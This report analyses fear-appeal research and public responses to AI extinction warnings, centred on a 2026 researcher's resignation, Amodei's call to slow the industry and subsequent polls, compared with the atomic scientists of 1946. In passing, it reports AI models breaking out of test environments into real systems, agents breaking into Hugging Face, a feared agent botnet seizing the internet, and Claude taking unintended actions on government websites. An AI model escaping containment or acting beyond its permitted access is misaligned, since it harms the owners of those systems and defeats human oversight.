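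The average effect was *d* = 0.29, where *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. At that size, a randomly chosen person who received the frightening message would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the message did nothing.

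Two other meta-analyses looked more closely at efficacy. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, and found just six. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) used 158 comparisons with 19,736 people to separate self-efficacy from response efficacy. Albarracín also worked on the 2015 study, which shares much of its data with the 2022 one, so the later study refines the earlier one but doesn't independently check it.

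| What the researchers compared | Effect (*d*) | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening messages with a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Frightening messages without one | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| High fear against moderate fear | −0.05 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| More threat, when efficacy was high | 0.31 | Peters, Ruiter and Kok |
| Messages saying that the remedy works | 0.35 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
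| Messages silent on whether it works | 0.18 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| Messages saying that the audience can do it | 0.29 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| Messages silent on whether the audience can do it | 0.31 | Bigsby and Albarracín |

Efficacy clearly helps, but the results do not support the claim that fear without a remedy backfires. Messages with no statement about efficacy still had a small positive effect, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, advice or audience for which fear appeals reliably did harm. In Peters, Ruiter and Kok's six studies, however, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Six studies are very few, but they are the ones that test Witte's model properly, and they measured actions instead of intentions. Together, the two results suggest that a warning without a remedy is more likely to be useless than harmful.

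Some individual experiments did match Witte's prediction. In one by Smerecnik and Ruiter (2010), some people read that condoms prevent HIV infection and others read that infection is possible even with a condom. The frightening message had a strong effect in the first case (0.76) and a slightly negative one in the second (−0.19), but each comparison involved only 30 people. Wurtele and Maddux (1987) found a very large effect (1.42) from a message with no efficacy statement. The results of small experiments vary so much by chance that either side can find one that supports its view.

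The comparison of high and moderate fear is relevant to Lewis Mumford's complaint that the louder the scientists shouted, the less he heard them. On average, high-fear messages were no more or less effective than moderate-fear ones, but this estimate comes from only 21 samples and is too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss or gain.

Bigsby and Albarracín's result is the most useful for judging the physicists. If it is right, people mainly need to hear that the remedy works, and reassuring them that they can carry it out (raising their "self-efficacy") adds little. The evidence on the second point is thin, because only one of the experiments they found varied self-efficacy on its own. Still, the result makes the public's fading hope for talks look like a bigger problem for the physicists than the vagueness of their requests to the public.

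These averages come mostly from health messages, though, which made up 80 per cent of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons. People can protect themselves from tetanus by getting vaccinated, whatever their neighbours do, but they have no such individual protection against nuclear war or uncontrolled AI. In the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, the average effect was 0.06, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found a larger effect for such topics, 0.24, but with a wide margin of error. They also found that advice to do something once worked about twice as well as advice to do something repeatedly, which is discouraging for a political movement that needs its supporters to keep acting for years.

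### Gloom about the climate

Climate change is closer to the case of AI, because one person's effort makes almost no difference to the outcome. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants from 63 countries. Some received alarming information meant to cause negative emotions, others did exercises such as writing a letter to a member of a future generation, and a control group read a literary passage.

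The gloomy information was the best of the 11 at getting people to share. After it, 12.1 per cent more participants than in the control group agreed to post a fact on social media about eating less meat and dairy (plausible range 9.8 to 14.6 per cent).

People who had received the gloomy information did less than the control group on the task that took effort. Participants could search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight. None of the other ten approaches beat the control group either, and three of them also reduced tree planting. The researchers planted 333,333 trees in all, or between five and six per participant out of a possible eight, so there was limited room for improvement.

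The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people who had already spent more time on the survey may simply have wanted to finish. The results therefore may not mean that gloom makes people talk and give up. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, while five approaches, not including the gloomy information, now appeared to increase planting.

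Making climate change feel close and personal was one of the approaches that reduced tree planting in the 2024 experiment. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (2025), which tested many of the same approaches, found that this one increased people's motivation to exert effort against climate change. The effect therefore probably depended partly on the task. This makes the 2024 experiment weak evidence that alarming information causes despair, though it is still good evidence that such information spreads.

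The experiment also measured support for policies such as higher carbon taxes, which is closer than tree planting to what the atomic scientists wanted from the public. None of the 11 approaches reduced that support, and the most successful, the letter to a future generation, raised it by only 2.6 per cent.

### Warnings about AI

People who read a few alarming headlines about AI become more worried about catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 that showed this. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none.

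The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether this worry would displace concern about present harms, as some critics of the warnings believe. They found no consistent evidence that it did. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce this result. Participants in all groups remained more worried about present harms from AI than about a catastrophe.

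This is good evidence about readers, but not about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people think about AI, points out that regulators' attention and research funding could still shift towards distant risks even if readers' concerns do not. A government office has to divide a limited budget among risks, while a reader can worry about more than one at once.

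In an American experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured belief in a remedy as well as fear. They mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions, and found that it made little difference. But they also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. After reading it, people had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that tests could make AI safe. The evidence on whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive.

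Under Witte's model, a campaigner would have reason to fear this loss of confidence in testing. If a warning about AI also persuades people that the proposed safeguards don't work, it weakens response efficacy while increasing the perceived threat. However, Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, and they asked different questions about testing before and after. The second set may have invited more doubtful answers. The evidence for a change in opinion about AI's effect on society is stronger because that question stayed the same.

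Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard event where Soares spoke about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky and Kestin raised counterarguments in a discussion. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5 per cent to 56.9 per cent. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

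The share of the audience who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent, so the audience did not conclude that nothing was worth doing. But agreeing takes no effort, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and the speaker helped to write the study. It shows that a book talk can change the views of some people who attend, but not how the public would respond.

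People who might be asked to act find some other warnings more compelling than those about existential risk. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Fifteen times, each person saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth of the six themes.

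The method ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked theme could still move people. It also assumes that people know what would make them sign a petition or contact a representative. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. One of their explanations for the ranking is that people avoid reminders of their own death. That fits poorly with the larger body of research, since Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions of this theory and found no support for any of them.

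Another of their explanations, more relevant to the comparison with the physicists, is that people engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own experience. Audiences for nuclear warnings had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This psychological version of the first disanalogy is plausible, but even in 1946, a year after Hiroshima, most people interviewed said they were not worried.

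### Who gives the warning

The AI experiments described above do not test whether a warning is more persuasive when it comes from someone who regrets building the technology, as campaigners often assume. Hoes and Gilardi deliberately gave all their headlines the same newspaper style, and the Harvard audience heard only one main speaker.

Tannenbaum and colleagues included an experiment by Umeh (2012) in which women received a frightening message about a health check from a more or a less credible source. The effect was 0.25 with the more credible source and 0.06 with the less credible one. Each comparison involved 134 women, so a difference of this size could easily be chance.

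If credibility matters, people who think AI companies' warnings are marketing should respond less to an executive than to someone who has resigned. An inexpensive experiment could test this by giving different readers the same text, attributed to a chief executive, a former employee or a university scientist. This would measure only trust, not whether a frightened expert leaves people feeling more helpless than a calm one does, which is probably more important for judging public despair.

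### Ten minutes of fear and five years of it

The physicists' campaign lasted about five years, whereas people in a typical experiment receive one message and answer questions straight afterwards. Of the 244 samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues gave the timing, researchers measured the result on the same day in 194 and after more than two weeks in only 27. Most of the experiments recorded what people thought or intended, and people often fail to do what they intend.

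With repetition, small effects might add up, or people might grow numb, as Mumford expected. One experiment in the meta-analysis, by Skilbeck and colleagues (1977), compared single and repeated exposure to a frightening message that asked women to change a habit. In both cases the message did worse than the comparison, with effects of −0.99 and −1.23. Both effects are large, but the groups had only 40 and 46 members, and the difference between one exposure and several is too small to be meaningful.

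None of the four AI studies reports a measure of hopelessness for any age group. The 18-to-24-year-olds who ranked existential risk fourth may have been more interested in it than older respondents were, but the ranking doesn't measure whether it depressed them. Someone who hears for years from scientists they admire that humanity will probably not survive might change their plans about education or children and still give the same answers in these surveys.

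The experiments nevertheless count against Lilienthal and Rabinowitch's view that the scientists had frightened people too much. If strong fear usually stopped people from responding sensibly, very frightening messages should have done clearly worse than moderate ones, but on average they did not.

Boyer's claim that frightened Americans turned to bigger weapons is harder to test in this way. In Witte's terms, a person who wants more bombs is still trying to control the danger, but with a different remedy from the one the scientists recommended. Many Americans may well have thought the arsenal had higher response efficacy than a treaty, meaning that it was more likely to protect them. An experiment that measures only whether people followed the advice would count such a person as unpersuaded and miss the change that worried Boyer. The positive averages are therefore weaker evidence against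 him than they first appear, and the importance of response efficacy partly supports him.

To test his idea on AI, researchers would have to give people a frightening message and then ask about two remedies: an international limit on AI, and a faster national effort to build it first. None of the four AI studies reports answers about both remedies, so the increase in worry that Hoes and Gilardi measured could lead to more support for a limit, for a faster national effort, or for both.

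## The AI researchers' warnings of 2026 and what followed

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, gave up his job building AI to warn about it on X. His posts drew more than 100 million views overnight, and senators from both parties responded within two days. This is the clearest case so far of someone who builds the technology winning a wide hearing before any catastrophe. None of the experiments on AI warnings tested the effect of giving up such a job to warn people, and Coxon's case doesn't isolate that effect, because other events that summer and autumn also frightened people.

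### What Coxon said and asked for

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. His job was to help make models more capable, although ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) described him on 13 September as a former safety researcher. He had therefore helped build the technology, as the physicists at Los Alamos had.

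Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes Coxon's thread at length. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said executives and senior researchers sound calmer in public than in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a gamble that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat).

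He was less definite about the remedy. He thought that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in had made it easier for American labs to agree on a slower pace, but that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. He asked other researchers to call for different conditions instead of just getting on with their work. He told Fox News, in an interview quoted by The Daily Wire (2026), that countries had no choice but to cooperate. The published accounts of his thread mention no bill to support or step that an ordinary reader could take. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that yet another doomsday post had left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

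Coxon also revealed no secrets. His readers learned how frightened an insider was, but very little about the models that wasn't already public. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would force the company to cut corners. He had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

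### Colleagues and critics

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes his estimate that there is a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. He thought the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that he also stressed that the risk from current models was low. He was worried about AI that helps to build ever more capable successors.

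The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that others soon agreed. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, thought a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control was possible in the very near term. Julie Steele, of OpenAI's safety team, said in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. In a post archived by The Code, an Anthropic safety researcher wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down".

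Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" and said the free market and cooperation with government could reduce the harms. His department was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill every human.

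Marcus was the only one of these critics to address whether the claim is true. The colleagues' replies confirm that Coxon had accurately described what people at the labs believed, which was most of what he had claimed to do, but they don't settle whether the claim is true either.

### The response in Washington

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports how members of Congress responded in the first day and a half. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for a kill switch. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and one of the loudest advocates of beating China to advanced AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the country needed guardrails. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged to brief other senators the following week.

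The next day Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a pause in advanced AI development. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) quotes his video, in which he told viewers they had probably never heard of Coxon until that day. In Britain, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the prime minister, called for an international treaty.

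Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded yet, so there was no share price to show what investors thought, but Anthropic was preparing a public offering. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the offering must wait until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims. It is hard to see what an investigator would have looked for, since Coxon had accused the company of a reckless strategy it discussed openly, not of hiding anything.

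### Why earlier resignations drew less notice

More senior people had said much the same before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares how many views their posts drew. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team and warned that "the world is in peril". After 48 hours, his post had about a million views, while Coxon's had more than 140 million. Mills notes that other researchers, particularly from Google, had also resigned over safety, but after years in their jobs.

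X counts a view each time it displays the post, so one person can account for several. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, treats the views as 100 million people, which is surely too many. Still, the way views are counted can't explain a difference of more than a hundredfold.

Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more willing to listen because it had turned against data centres. People who already resented the industry may have been quicker to believe warnings about it. A majority first opposed data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving. By September, 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity rates.

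His other explanation is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. Cascades can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts share a post first, and they spread true claims as readily as false ones. If luck played a large part, the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right, and the next researcher to resign cannot count on an audience of similar size.

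The summer's security incidents are an obvious third explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Sharma resigned before this and Coxon after it. But more than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, also after the Hugging Face break-in, and Congress did not respond to them as it did to Coxon. The incidents probably made his warning more believable but were not enough to make it famous. It may also have helped that he was one person with a simple story, that a serving colleague confirmed it, and that congressional elections were two months away. A single episode cannot show how much each of these contributed.

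Some of the political response began before the resignation. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on 3 September that Sanders had announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence and had again called for a pause. He had made his main plan public five days before the resignation, though later news reports often mention his plans as a reaction to it.

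### Amodei's September essay

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He does not give Coxon's resignation as a reason.

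Amodei thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
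2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all agreed within hours, according to Trent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A speed limit that everyone obeyed would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, much as the Soviet Union thought the Baruch Plan would preserve America's.

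The essay came four days after the resignation, and Trent found the timing suspicious. But Anthropic had recently said, before Coxon's posts, that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted, and its employees had helped to organise opinion in July. Coxon may have hastened the essay or won it a warmer reception, but he is unlikely to have changed the company's position in four days.

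### What the polls can show

Most Americans surveyed had expressed fear of AI well before September. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News/YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53 per cent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The survey also found that 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots considered them at least somewhat helpful. Support for regulation was already high too, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

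Several polls followed the resignation. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, has the fullest results.

| Date | Pollster and sample | Question, shortened | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | YouGov, US adults | Are you concerned that AI could cause the end of humanity? | 37% concerned |
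| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News, 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| June 2026 | Verasight, 1,690 adults | Should the government be able to block an AI system found to pose a risk? | 80% in favour |
| June 2026 | Verasight, same poll | Should AI systems have an independent review before deployment? | 89% in favour |
| September 2026 | Poll reported by Common Dreams, Americans | Could AI end humanity? | 63% feared so |
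| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University, national sample of adults | Are you concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University, same poll | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% in favour |

The apparent steep rise in the answers about humanity's survival, from 37 to 73 per cent, compares responses to different questions. A person can be somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival while thinking it unlikely to destroy humanity. Headlines also exaggerated the results. Landymore (2026) reported on a Politico poll from the same week under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which may describe the same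 poll, reports that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk, a milder response than the terror in Landymore's title.

Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the resignation, which provides a better test. In September, 53 per cent of its respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. This suggests that the resignation did not make people more negative about AI in general, though it could have raised their fear of extinction without changing how they expected AI to affect their daily lives. Support for regulation had little room to rise after June.

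In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74 per cent of respondents also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac had already described trust in AI as low in March, but that result was about the technology, so the two polls cannot show whether trust in the companies fell. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, viewed AI less favourably in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes.

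Concern also grew unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares results from 2023 and 2026, though the 2026 figures may predate the resignation. Concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 per cent. Cruz's alarm was therefore not simply a response to growing fear among his own voters.

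The polls therefore give little reason to think Coxon changed many minds. He may instead have made more people talk about a fear they already had, and shown politicians that they could safely voice it. To measure his effect on opinion, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same questions again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has a suitable panel, since 1,241 of the people it interviewed in June and July had also taken part in February and March.

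A later poll repeating the September questions would be needed to show whether any change lasted. Even that poll would be hard to interpret, because on 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. Someone who became more worried in November might have been reacting to that disclosure without ever having heard of Coxon.

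Quinnipiac's September poll found that 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, found that Americans wanted slower development but not a halt. This is closer to Amodei's position than to Sanders's, although most of the public did not trust people like Amodei. Quinnipiac's respondents also worried more about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 per cent). Fear that an enemy will misuse AI could make voters want their own country to stay ahead.

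### September 2026 beside 1945 and 1946

Coxon's warning spread much faster than the warning from the physicists' associations, which stayed quiet in public for their first two months. But nearly everyone had already heard of the bomb from the news. The physicists had to explain what it meant for the future, whereas Coxon had to convince people there was a danger at all.

The physicists rented an office, recruited members and lobbied for months to get the attention of Congress, while a junior employee with four months at his company got it in two days. He built on the work of Hinton and others, who had been making the argument for years, and of his colleagues, who had organised their statement in July. The physicists' organisation also helped them win a second day of hearings on the May-Johnson bill, and it meant they could keep arguing about a bill long after the newspapers had lost interest,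 which one person who has left the industry will find hard to do.

The atomic scientists also had a more definite remedy once Acheson and Lilienthal's committee had drawn up its plan in March 1946. Coxon offered a general aim, and within days politicians and executives had attached various remedies to his warning. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would set up oversight of advanced models, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until there were safety rules. In late November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz lists as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Worried voters in 2026 had little help in judging which of these remedies would work.

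AI companies could act without waiting for a government. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, and in November it postponed training its next model. In 1946, no physicist or laboratory had the authority to slow the American bomb programme. Congress could grant the physicists' demand for civilian control of atomic energy, just as it can regulate American AI companies. But international control of the bomb needed Stalin's consent, and a global limit on AI would need China's.

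The physicists got a law, the Atomic Energy Act, about a year after Hiroshima. By early December 2026, Amodei was still proposing principles for an AI law, and the clearest results of the autumn were voluntary steps that a company could reverse. It would be unfair to call this a failure yet, because three months after Hiroshima the physicists had no law either, and the bill they were fighting was still before Congress.

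The AI researchers won the public's attention after the summer's break-in, which had hurt nobody. This one case disproves the claim that experts can win that attention only after a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that they would have won it without any incident. It is much weaker evidence about lasting control, which takes years to establish and can fail long after the public has started listening, as international control of the bomb did.
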